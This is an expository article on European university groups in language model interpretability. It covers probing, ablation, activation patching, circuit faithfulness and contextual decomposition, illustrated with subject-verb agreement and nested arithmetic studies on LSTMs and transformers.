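# European university groups in language model interpretability

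## The groups, the models they study and the basic methods

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Training sets its millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody specifies what those weights should compute. Interpretability researchers try to work out what they do compute by studying the intermediate numbers the network produces as it turns text into a prediction.

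University groups in Europe have done this since about 2016. The early studies in the field, as Saphra and Wiegreffe recount in *Mechanistic?* (2024), looked for linguistic structure in recurrent networks, and the field grew quickly once transformers arrived; a separate community, with roots in computer vision and AI safety, later set out to reverse-engineer the same models into circuits. The main European groups, with the people who led the work and the methods they developed, are these:

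| Place | Leading researchers | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Willem Zuidema, Dieuwke Hupkes, Jaap Jumelet, Samira Abnar, Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle | Classifiers trained on internal states; splitting a prediction into its sources; tracing attention back to the input; finding circuits |
| Tilburg | Grzegorz Chrupała, Afra Alishahi, Hosein Mohebbi | Measuring how words mix inside a transformer |
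| Edinburgh | Ivan Titov, Elena Voita | Scoring classifiers by description length |
| Zurich (ETH) | Ryan Cotterell, Tiago Pimentel | Scoring classifiers by mutual information |
| Copenhagen | Isabelle Augenstein, Pepa Atanasova, Anders Søgaard | Testing whether explanations are faithful |
| Barcelona (UPC) | Javier Ferrando, Marta Costa-jussà | Measuring how words mix; information flow routes |
| Groningen | Arianna Bisazza, Gabriele Sarti | Attributing predictions to inputs and components |
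| Lausanne (EPFL) | Robert West, Chris Wendler, Antoine Bosselut | Reading the "latent language" of multilingual models |
| Grenoble | Maxime Peyrard, Maxime Méloux | Testing whether a circuit explanation is unique |
| Oslo | Yves Scherrer | Analysing multilingual models |

Several of these people moved between institutions. Edinburgh belongs with the continental groups because Voita and Titov each listed both Edinburgh and Amsterdam as affiliations in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Pimentel was at Cambridge when he and Cotterell began their work on probing. By 2024 Voita and Costa-jussà were at Meta. Ferrando, of the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, was an intern there when he and Voita developed the method in *Information Flow Routes* (2024).

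### One sentence through a recurrent network

Much of the early European work tested models on subject-verb agreement, because it is clear which word determines the correct verb form. In "The boy near the cars greets the guy", for example, a model has to keep track of the singular "boy" despite the plural "cars" in between to predict "greets" rather than "greet".

A recurrent network reads one word at a time. At each step $t$ it combines a vector for the current word, $x_t$, with the vector it produced one step earlier, the hidden state $h_{t-1}$. The result is a new hidden state $h_t$, and an output layer turns that into probabilities for the next word. In the simplest version every new word rewrites the whole hidden state, so older information fades easily. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second vector, the cell $c_t$, and three gates that control it. In the notation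 of Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication number by number, and $g_t$ is the candidate for new content. Each gate is a vector of values between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current word and the previous hidden state. The forget gate is $f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It sets how much of the old cell the network keeps. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content the network adds, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell passes into the hidden state.

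In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, a French and Dutch team, tracked these gates in sentences of this kind. Their LSTM had two layers of 650 units and was trained on Wikipedia text. One unit stores singular subjects. At "boy" its forget gate drops and its input gate opens, which clears the old content and stores the singular value. Over "near the cars" the forget gate stays close to 1 and the input gate stays mostly shut, so the plural noun hardly changes the cell. Just before the verb the output gate opens, and the stored value raises the probability of singular verb forms.

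Some of the work in this literature uses recurrent networks other than LSTMs. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) studied simple recurrent networks and gated recurrent units (GRUs) in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*. GRUs have two gates and no separate memory cell.

### The same sentence through a transformer

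A transformer has no hidden state that passes from word to word. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each, and then processes all positions in parallel through a stack of layers. At every position it keeps a running sum of vectors, the residual stream. Each layer adds to that sum twice, once from an attention block and once from a feed-forward block:

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x' + \mathrm{FFN}(x')$$

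Attention moves information between positions. An attention block contains several heads that work side by side. At the position of "cars", a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from each position up to that point. It turns the matches into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. Every position also supplies a value vector, the content available for copying. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds up the results and passes them through an output matrix into the residual stream at "cars":

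$$\mathrm{Attn}^h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij}\, x_j W^h_V W^h_O$$

If an attention head at "cars" gave "boy" a weight of 0.8, and the value vector of "boy" encoded "singular", the residual stream at "cars" would contain the grammatical number of the correct noun. The model has to predict the verb from this stream.

An attention weight alone can mislead, because a large weight on a value vector close to zero transfers almost nothing. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) starts from a second problem, which arises in the upper layers. By then the vector above "boy" has taken in information from other tokens, so a weight on that position is no longer a weight on that word. The degree to which a token's vector takes in information from other tokens is called context mixing.

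The feed-forward block treats each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation in which each column of the first matrix detects a pattern, and the block adds the matching row of the second matrix to the residual stream in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present.

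The output layer multiplies the last vector in the stream by an "unembedding" matrix, $W_U$, to give one score, or logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Since every block only adds to the stream, the logit of "greets" is the sum of contributions from each head, each feed-forward block and the original token vector, provided one treats layer normalisation, a rescaling step, as constant. Many of the later methods depend on this, including the logit lens, which applies the output layer to intermediate vectors.

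In GPT-type models, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Models such as BERT also use later positions and learn by filling in masked words.

### Probing, attribution, ablation and patching

Researchers use a probe, or diagnostic classifier, to test whether a model's hidden states contain some property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular. They run the model on many sentences, record its hidden states, and train a small classifier to predict the property from them, without changing the model. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the hidden states contain the information in a form the classifier can extract. This does not show that the language model uses the information.

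Attribution is for a different question: how much did this word, or this component, contribute to this output? One simple recipe takes the gradient of the output score with respect to each input vector, which measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in that vector. For agreement it makes more sense to attribute the difference between the logits of "greets" and "greet", so that whatever favours both verbs equally cancels out. A component whose output is $f^c$ then gets the direct score

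$$f^c W_U[\text{greets}] - f^c W_U[\text{greet}]$$

Different attribution methods can give quite different scores for the same prediction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that even a correct score shows only which inputs mattered, not how the network processed them.

In ablation, researchers remove a component and measure the effect on the model's performance. Lakretz and colleagues set LSTM units to zero one at a time. Zeroing the unit for singular subjects reduced accuracy on sentences like "The boy near the cars" from 87.2% to 54.2%, close to guessing. Zeroing a different unit, for plural subjects, reduced accuracy on sentences like "The boys near the car" from 92.0% to 48.0%. However, zero is an arbitrary replacement, since later parts of a network may depend on a component's usual average. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability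 in the Wild*, got noisy results from zeroing, so they replaced each component's output with its mean over a set of reference sentences.

Activation patching shows what happens when a component takes the value it would have had on another input. Researchers run the model on "The boys near the cars", save an activation, then run the model on "The boy near the cars" and replace the new activation with the saved one. If the preferred verb shifts from "greets" to "greet", the output depends on number information at that spot. Because the replacement comes from a real run, it is less likely than a zero to push the network into a state it would not normally enter. However, researchers have to design matched pairs of sentences. Ferrando and colleagues also warn of self-repair, where later components compensate for the change, hiding the importance of the component under study.

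Probing shows that information is present in a model, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, did both on one LSTM in Amsterdam. They trained probes to predict grammatical number. Then, right after the LSTM had read the subject, they adjusted its hidden state and cell slightly to move the probes' predictions towards the correct answer. The LSTM read the rest of the sentence as usual and preferred the correct verb in 85.4% of sentences, up from 78.1% without the intervention. This gain shows that the later computation depends on the features the probes had found. It does not show that the LSTM became better at grammar, because the experimenters supplied the correct answer.

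### Circuits and the indirect object task

Ablation and patching can also show which components work together. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's components and connections that carries out a particular task. The standard example comes from outside Europe. Wang and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and at Berkeley, studied how GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". The model, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, gave the indirect object a higher score (logit) than the subject in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, with an average difference of 3.56.

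To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They patched in activations from sentences with three unrelated names, one connection at a time, and looked for heads whose replacement changed the gap. They ended up with 26 heads, which between them find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left:

- At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has already occurred, and where.
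- At the last word, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass that signal on, which reduces the attention later heads pay to "John".
- Name mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

Some of the remaining heads were surprising. Negative name movers lower the model's score for the correct answer. Backup name movers do little until researchers disable the regular ones, and then they take over, so disabling all the regular name movers shrank the gap by only 5%.

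If the model does find the answer by discarding the repeated name, a second mention of "Mary" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the share of cases in which the model ranked "John" above "Mary" rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding a mention of "John" instead did not hurt performance. They conceded that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit, so the result supports the account but does not prove it. The task is still a common test case and appears again in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), partly because its single-token answer is easy to score.

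### Two meanings of "faithful"

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used to reach its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A heat map that highlights "boy" looks right to English speakers whether or not the network relied on that word, so human approval is the wrong test of faithfulness. They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies the model and it is always possible to find inputs on which the two differ.

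The faithfulness of a circuit is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head outside their circuit of 26, left the feed-forward blocks in place, and measured the gap between the two names again. It was within 0.46 of the original 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. Other researchers compute a ratio in which 1 is a perfect match. This ratio can exceed 1, and *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a score of 3.48. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), a circuit's score is also highly sensitive to how one ablates the rest of the network, for example whether one removes whole heads or single connections.

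A circuit can do well on this measure and still be a poor explanation in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. If a model contains two identical circuits in parallel, for example, either one alone may reproduce the behaviour perfectly, but an account that mentions only one leaves out half of what the model does. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, had matched the full model about as well as the 26-head circuit did, but it failed this test when they removed heads at random or one class at a time. The 26-head circuit passed in those cases but failed when they searched for the sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model differ most. The difference reached as much as 3.09, nearly the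 size of the whole effect, and most of these sets had no obvious interpretation.

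## Diagnostic classifiers and what a recurrent network keeps track of

The Amsterdam group began with arithmetic. For a sum such as 5 − (2 − 3), researchers can write out complete procedures and work out which values each would have to store after every word. In ordinary sentences, a network can often reach the right answer by a shortcut, and nobody can list all the shortcuts in advance. In *Diagnostic Classifiers*, Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016) compared two procedures for arithmetic by training classifiers to see which of each procedure's values they could recover from a network's hidden states.

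Hupkes (2020) acknowledges in *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing* that several other groups, including Gelderloos and Chrupała in Tilburg, proposed probes at about the same time. The Amsterdam version stood out because it tested whole algorithms step by step, whereas a typical probe tests for a single property. Hupkes and colleagues had also plotted the activations of all 15 hidden units while a network read three expressions. A few units seemed to react to plus and minus signs, but it was hard to conclude much from that, and such plots miss anything a network spreads over several units.

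### Two procedures for a nested sum

The artificial language has words for the whole numbers from −10 to 10, for plus and minus, and for the two brackets. Every operation gets its own pair of brackets, so the example becomes ( 5 − ( 2 − 3 ) ), which is nine words long. The network reads the words one at a time, then gives the value of the whole expression.

The recursive strategy solves the inner brackets first. At each opening bracket, it saves the result so far and the pending operator on a stack, a list where the last item added is the first removed, and starts again from zero. At the closing bracket, it retrieves them and combines them with the result from inside the brackets.

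The cumulative strategy keeps one running total and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives. It therefore has to track whether the next number should be added or subtracted, which the Amsterdam group called the mode. A minus sign flips the mode, an opening bracket saves it on a stack and a closing bracket restores it. In the example, the first minus sign switches the mode to subtraction, so the strategy subtracts the 2. The second switches it back, so the strategy adds the 3.

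| Word read | ( | 5 | − | ( | 2 | − | 3 | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative: running total | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cumulative: mode | + | + | − | − | − | + | + | − | + |
| Recursive: current result | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 6 | 6 |
| Recursive: last result on the stack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | none |

Both strategies end at 6, so the answer alone doesn't show which one a network uses. But after the word "2", the cumulative strategy holds 3, while the recursive one holds 2 and has 5 on the stack.

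To test a strategy, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to a trained network's hidden states $h_t$:

$$\hat{z}_t = w \cdot h_t + b$$

They chose $w$ and $b$ to bring $\hat{z}_t$ as close as possible to the value the strategy prescribes at step $t$. They used a linear classifier because a more powerful one might compute the running total itself from traces of the individual words, and its success would then be little evidence that the network tracked the total.

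### Which procedure fits the hidden states

Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 simple recurrent networks and 20 GRUs, each with 15 hidden units. The training set had 3,000 expressions for each of five lengths: one, two, four, five and seven numbers. The test expressions contained up to nine numbers, or 33 words including brackets. Three of the simple networks learned nothing about the structure, and the other 17 still made large errors. The GRUs did much better. Their errors grew slowly with length and did not jump at the lengths missing from training. Hupkes later added 20 LSTMs, which gave similar results.

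The group also trained eight tree-shaped networks, which receive the bracket structure in advance and combine vectors from the innermost bracket outwards. Six of them classified one expression's value as larger than, smaller than or equal to another's with 98% to 99% accuracy. The design forces these networks to work recursively, so their strategy was already known, whereas the GRU had to learn one.

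On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the values that the classifiers read from the best GRU correlated at 0.95 with the cumulative totals and 0.52 with the recursive results. Even a purely cumulative network would show some correlation with the recursive results, because the two strategies can hold the same value, as they do at five of the nine steps in the worked example. The classifier for the mode was 98% to 100% accurate on expressions of up to five numbers and 93% accurate on those with nine.

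The comparison is more convincing than either figure alone because both classifiers had the same form and worked from the same hidden states. If a linear classifier could produce any plausible sequence of values from 15 numbers, it should have produced the recursive ones too.

The fit was poor, though, for right-branching expressions such as ( 3 + ( 4 − ( 5 + 1 ) ) ), where the brackets close together at the end, and excellent for left-branching ones such as ( ( ( 3 − 1 ) − 5 ) − 4 ). In 2016 Veldhoen and colleagues took this as support for the cumulative strategy, because deeper nesting puts more on the stack. In the journal version, they took the same result as evidence against it. In a right-branching expression no number follows a closing bracket, so the saved modes never matter, whereas a left-branching expression requires a saved mode after almost every closing bracket. The cumulative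 strategy should therefore have trouble with left-branching expressions, which the GRU handled well.

Hupkes later proposed a shortcut that would explain this. The network might save something only when a bracket follows a minus sign. In a left-branching expression all the opening brackets come at the start, so there is nothing to save. The shortcut requires the network to track whether it is inside the scope of a minus sign and how many brackets have to close before that scope ends. New classifiers recovered both from GRUs and LSTMs with very few errors.

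This follow-up shows that a classifier can put large weights on units it doesn't need. The classifier for minus scope put large weights on several units, but in the best GRU and the best LSTM, a single unit was enough to predict minus scope almost perfectly when Hupkes set all the other weights to zero.

In 2018, the group changed the internal state of a network processing English sentences to see whether its output changed too. None of the arithmetic studies had done this with the running total.

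### Subject-verb agreement, step by step

Giulianelli and colleagues studied an LSTM language model that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia. They took 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb and trained classifiers to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. Each classifier took its input from the hidden state, the cell state or one of the three gates, in either the first or the second layer. They then tested the classifiers separately on sentences where the LSTM had preferred the correct verb and those where it had preferred the wrong one.

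When the LSTM was right, classifiers on the second layer were 90% accurate using the hidden state, 91% using the cell and 86% to 87% using the gates. Accuracy on the first layer was 68% to 76%. When the LSTM was wrong, accuracy on the second layer fell to between 60% and 65%.

These figures are averages over whole sentences. Accuracy peaked at or just after the subject and the verb, and it was above chance even before the subject had appeared. Hupkes suspected that this early accuracy came from words like "a", which can only introduce a singular noun. If so, the probe's early success did not depend on the LSTM representing sentence structure.

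To test whether the LSTM stores number in the same form throughout a sentence, the team borrowed a technique from neuroscience. They trained a separate classifier for each step between subject and verb and tested each one at all the other steps. The classifier trained at the subject did badly at later steps, but those trained on the words in between worked well on one another's data. The LSTM therefore seemed to store number in one form just after reading the subject, then switch to a more stable one.

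The same test showed where errors begin. Each sentence had an "attractor" three words after the subject, a noun of the opposite number such as "cars" in "The boy near the cars". When the LSTM went on to choose the wrong verb, the classifiers were already less accurate at the subject and the next word, before the attractor appeared. After the attractor, their accuracy fell below chance. Since they were choosing between two options, this means they were still picking up something, most likely the attractor's number. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded instead that the information about the subject's number was gone.

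Since the trouble started at the subject, that is where the team adjusted the LSTM's state. The adjustment is a small step that reduces the classifier's error $L$, measured against the correct number:

$$h' = h - \eta \, \nabla_h L, \qquad \eta = 0.5$$

If a logistic classifier with weights $w$ gives the plural a probability $p$, and $y$ is 1 when the correct answer is plural and 0 when it is singular, then the gradient of the cross-entropy error with respect to the hidden state is $(p - y)\,w$. The hidden state therefore moves along the classifier's weights, and it moves further the more wrong the classifier is. The researchers updated the cell state in the same way, in both layers.

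In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the LSTM at first gave "suggest" a slightly better score than "suggests" (−5.70 against −5.75, where higher is better). After the intervention, "suggest" scored −6.44 and "suggests" −5.69, while the scores of the words between the subject and the verb hardly changed. The classifiers also became more accurate at later steps, including those that read the gates, which the intervention had not directly changed. The small adjustment at the subject had changed how the LSTM processed the rest of the sentence.

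The overall gain of about seven percentage points represents only three more correct answers, 35 instead of 32, on a test set of 41 sentences. A second, more informative set had 369 nonsense sentences, made by replacing the content words with random words of the same grammatical type. Accuracy there rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, a gain of 18 sentences. The team did not report the effect of a random push of the same size, a comparison that later studies often include.

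### Two units for number and one for syntax

Lakretz and colleagues studied the same LSTM but started with ablation. Of its 1,300 units, only two consistently mattered for the hard cases, a singular unit and a plural unit, both in the second layer. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs, with a dash where ablation lowered accuracy by less than ten points.

| Sentence type | Intact LSTM | Without the singular unit | Without the plural unit |
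|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy greets" | 100 | – | – |
| "The boy near the cars greets" | 87.2 | 54.2 | – |
| "The boys near the car greet" | 92.0 | – | 48.0 |
| "The boys near the cars greet" | 99.0 | – | 78.3 |
| "The boys near Pat greet" | 68.9 | – | 39.9 |
| "The boy openly and deliberately greets" | 98.7 | 82 | – |
| "The boys openly and deliberately greet" | 99.3 | – | 79.2 |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 93.9 | – | 75.3 |

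The singular unit looks unimportant on the Wikipedia sentences. Its role shows up only in sentences designed to require it, so the authors stressed the value of controlled test material.

In short sentences the LSTM could do without either unit, because other units also carry number. Lakretz and colleagues found ten that track only the number of the most recent noun. They also trained a classifier at the subject on all the units except the two special ones. Around the second noun its score fell to zero, where guessing gives 0.5, so it was reliably giving the wrong number. This fits the below-chance scores in the Amsterdam study, and plausibly explains the two forms of storage as a crude record of the last noun and a protected record of the subject.

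The team did use a probe to study what controls when the gates of the number units open and close. They trained a regression model to predict, from the hidden states, how many phrases are still open at each word, and it explained 85% of the variance. Then they ablated the units with the largest weights in that model, all at once, and agreement got worse in most of the sentence types with an intervening noun.

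One of these units was easy to interpret. Its activity stays high from the subject to the verb and drops right after. It has some of the strongest positive connections to the forget gates of both number units, and some of the strongest negative connections to their input gates. So while it is active, it preserves the stored number and blocks input from new nouns. The probe only supplied candidates, and the evidence for this unit's role comes from its connections and activity. The researchers could not identify a role for the other units the probe picked out.

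Hupkes inferred that an LSTM with such a compact, local storage mechanism must fail on certain sentences in which one long dependency is nested inside another.

A network can also store grammatical number without dividing it between one singular unit and one plural unit. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) examines Pythia-70M, a small transformer, with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split a hidden state into a long list of simpler features. Activating plural features made the model produce plural verbs, but activating the corresponding singular features was less effective at producing singular verbs. This suggests that the transformer marks the plural and treats the singular as the default.

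### What survives, and why a good probe is not enough

Hardly anyone builds language models from LSTMs any more, but much of the method is still in use. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), which studies how transformers update a changing state, also derives predictions from rival algorithms. One candidate algorithm first computes the parity of the state, a two-valued summary of it, and works out the rest separately. If a model uses this algorithm, a probe for parity should reach 100% accuracy at a fixed layer, while a probe for the full state should keep improving with depth. The study also derives what activation patching should show under each algorithm, and the arithmetic studies had no equivalent of this.

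Linear probes remain among the most widely used tools for finding concepts inside language models, according to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026). Recent work has also returned to arithmetic. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) looks for the intermediate result 9 while a model works on "2 + 3 * 3 =".

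*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), which covers models from GPT-2 to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, describes a stronger version of the 2018 intervention. At each word, the method checks whether the model is likely to choose among "is", "are", "was" and "were". If so, it mirrors the hidden state across a single axis for grammatical number, and the model produces the wrong verb form. Like the 2018 intervention, the method changes number inside the model and measures the effect on the verb, but it doesn't get the axis from a trained classifier.

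The 2016 reasoning that high accuracy "supports the hypothesis" that a network computes a value has held up less well, because a classifier needs only a correlation between the hidden state and the label. The hidden state may contain the information as a by-product that no later step uses, or the classifier may learn the task itself, for instance by memorising which words go with which label. Researchers now use control tasks to check for this second problem.

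Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested this on a task similar to the Amsterdam sums. They trained small transformers, with two layers of one attention head each, on nested brackets of 20 or more types. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent unclosed bracket. Linear probes recovered the nesting depth (a correlation of 0.67 with the true value) and, less well, the distance between brackets in the tree structure (0.35).

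The researchers then removed the directions that the probes relied on. If $P$ is the projection onto those directions, the new hidden state is $h' = h - Ph$. Removing eight distance directions lowered accuracy on far-apart brackets by 1.5 percentage points, while removing eight random directions lowered it by 48.5. Removing the depth directions made no difference in the harder versions of the task. But in those versions, blocking the second layer's attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy by 96.7 points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4.

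The model apparently uses depth and distance to find the matching bracket. When Sharma and colleagues removed probe directions from the queries and keys, which determine where attention goes, the attention weight on the matching bracket dropped by 0.78 to 0.89. Removing the information from the output of the final block, where the probes had read it, had little effect, possibly because the attention heads had already run by that point. An ablation without effect therefore rules out use of the information only at the place where it was removed.

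A failed probe can mislead too. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the vectors at the objects' positions changed the model's answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well, but patching had no effect.

Even when a model uses a property, the probe's weights may point to the wrong features. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a probe for whether a statement is true into sparse-autoencoder features. Ablating the features most closely aligned with the probe rarely changed the model's behaviour. When features were chosen by how active they were as well as by alignment, ablating them changed the behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often. The Amsterdam intervention successfully moved the LSTM's state along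 the classifier's weights, but these results suggest that other directions might have worked better.

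## Contextual decomposition of a prediction into its sources

Contextual decomposition calculates how much of an LSTM's output score comes from a chosen word or phrase, using one ordinary run of the network. It needs no training, whereas a diagnostic classifier needs a hypothesis, labelled examples and training for every property it tests. Murdoch and colleagues, at Berkeley and Google Brain, introduced the method in 2018 for networks that classify reviews as positive or negative, and the Amsterdam group adapted it to language models a year later.

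### Splitting one step of an LSTM

Suppose the chosen phrase is "The boy" in "The boy near the cars greets". At every step, the method writes both of the LSTM's vectors as a sum of two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

The $\beta$ part comes from the phrase alone, and the $\gamma$ part is everything else, including interactions between the phrase and the other words. Since the output layer is linear, multiplying the final $\beta$ by that layer's weights gives the phrase's own contribution to the score of "greets".

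The gates make this difficult, because each one applies a curved function to a sum, and there is no single correct way to divide the result among the inputs. Murdoch and colleagues add the inputs one at a time, record how much each one changes the result, and average over all possible orders. This is the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for sharing a joint payoff among players. For two inputs to a tanh function, the share of $y_1$ is

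$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

If the phrase contributes 1.0 and everything else contributes 0.5, the output is tanh(1.5) = 0.905. When the phrase is added first, its share is tanh(1.0) = 0.762. When it is added last, its share is 0.905 − tanh(0.5) = 0.905 − 0.462 = 0.443. The average of the two is 0.602. The same calculation gives the rest a share of 0.303, and the two shares add up to 0.905.

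Dividing the forget gate in this way gives $f_t = f^\beta + f^\gamma + f^b$, where $f^b$ is the share of the bias term, the constant $b_f$ in the gate's formula. The current word counts towards $f^\beta$ if it belongs to the phrase and towards $f^\gamma$ if it does not. The input gate $i_t$ and the candidate content $g_t$ split into three parts as well. Multiplying out the cell update, $f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$, then produces 15 products. Murdoch and colleagues credit a product to the phrase only if it contains a phrase part and nothing from the other words. Five products qualify:

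$$\beta^c_t = (f^\beta + f^b) \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + i^\beta \odot (g^\beta + g^b) + i^b \odot g^\beta$$

The other ten go to $\gamma^c_t$. To get the hidden state, the method splits $\tanh(c_t)$ in the same way and multiplies each share by the whole output gate.

On the review "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition gave "my favorite" a positive score and "used to be" a negative one, while four older methods rated "favorite" as neutral or negative. Murdoch and colleagues also collected film reviews in which a long passage went against the overall verdict, and measured how well each method's scores separated positive from negative passages, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, and the best alternative, a simple gradient method, reached 0.61.

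### Choosing which interactions count

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, applied contextual decomposition to the Wikipedia LSTM from the agreement studies. They found the original rule too strict for this purpose because the words between subject and verb affect when the network should keep or use the subject's number. If "near the cars" holds the forget gate open, the product $f^\gamma \odot \beta^c_{t-1}$ is the stored number of "boy", but the original rule assigns it to everything else.

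Their generalised version therefore lets the user choose which products to count. For the contribution of a phrase, they added the two products in which the phrase supplies the content and other words control the gate:

$$f^\gamma \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + i^\gamma \odot g^\beta$$

They left out the reverse case, where the phrase controls the gate and other words supply the content. They also counted the product of the two bias terms, $i^b \odot g^b$, only while the LSTM is processing the phrase. Unlike Murdoch and colleagues, they split the output gate too.

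The same freedom makes it possible to treat the bias terms as a separate source. In this setting, every word goes into $\gamma$, while $\beta$ starts from the LSTM's initial state and collects the contributions of the bias terms. The initial state is the LSTM's state after reading a full stop and an end-of-sentence marker, which worked better than starting from zeros. The words can still open and close the gates, but they add no content to $\beta$. Another setting drops every product that involves a bias term.

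### Singular and masculine as defaults

For the agreement test, Jumelet and colleagues compared the two verb forms using only the $\beta$ part of their scores. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the correct form scored higher.

| Sentence type | Full LSTM | Subject only | Bias terms and initial state only | Subject without bias-term products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy greets" | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
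| "The boys greet" | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 |
| "The boy near the car greets" | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| "The boy near the cars greets" | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| "The boys near the car greet" | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| "The boys near the cars greet" | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |
| "The boys near Pat greet" | 68.9 | 98.3 | 1.3 | 99.9 |

A plural subject is enough for the LSTM to predict a plural verb. In "The boys near Pat greet", counting only the subject's contribution raises accuracy by almost 30 points, because the singular noun "Pat" no longer interferes. In "The boy greets", the subject's contribution alone gives lower accuracy than the full LSTM. The rest of the support for the singular verb comes from the bias terms and the initial state, which favour the singular almost every time, even without any content from the words. Jumelet and colleagues concluded that singular is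 the default, and that the LSTM predicts a plural verb only when a word provides evidence for it.

The next test, on pronouns, used 500 sentences for each combination of male and female characters, such as "The father likes the woman, because he/she". With two men, the LSTM always gave "he" the higher probability, and with two women it did so in 1.2% of sentences. With one of each, it tended to favour the pronoun matching the grammatical subject's gender. The contribution of the bias terms and the initial state, however, favoured "he" in 100% of sentences for every combination. The output layer's own bias term also favours "he", at 7.75 compared with 6.09 for "she". In sentences about two women, the subject's contribution alone favoured "he" in 0.8% of cases, but adding the output layer's bias term raised this to 77.2%.

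The LSTM preferred "he" in every sentence where both characters had stereotypically male jobs, and in 84.6% of sentences where both had stereotypically female jobs, such as nurse or housekeeper. The female stereotype was usually too weak to overcome the model's masculine default.

Word frequency could explain the masculine default, because "he" was nearly four times as common as "she" in the training text. It does not obviously explain the singular default, because the plural verb forms in the agreement test were more than five times as common as the singular forms. However, English plural verb forms also serve as infinitives, so part of that gap may come from infinitives rather than verbs with plural subjects.

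Later work on other models mostly supports the asymmetry. Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, trained three new LSTMs and examined their word vectors instead of their gates. A single unit separated male from female words with about 90% accuracy. Female words drove its development, while information about male words was spread over the other units. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, which found a plural marker in Pythia-70M, also reports that activation patching has asymmetric effects in all three models it examines, which it attributes to the language the models learn from. But *Language acquisition* (2023) found that language models favoured plural verbs early in training and never stopped doing so on harder sentence types. The singular default may therefore depend on the model, the stage of training and the type of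 sentence.

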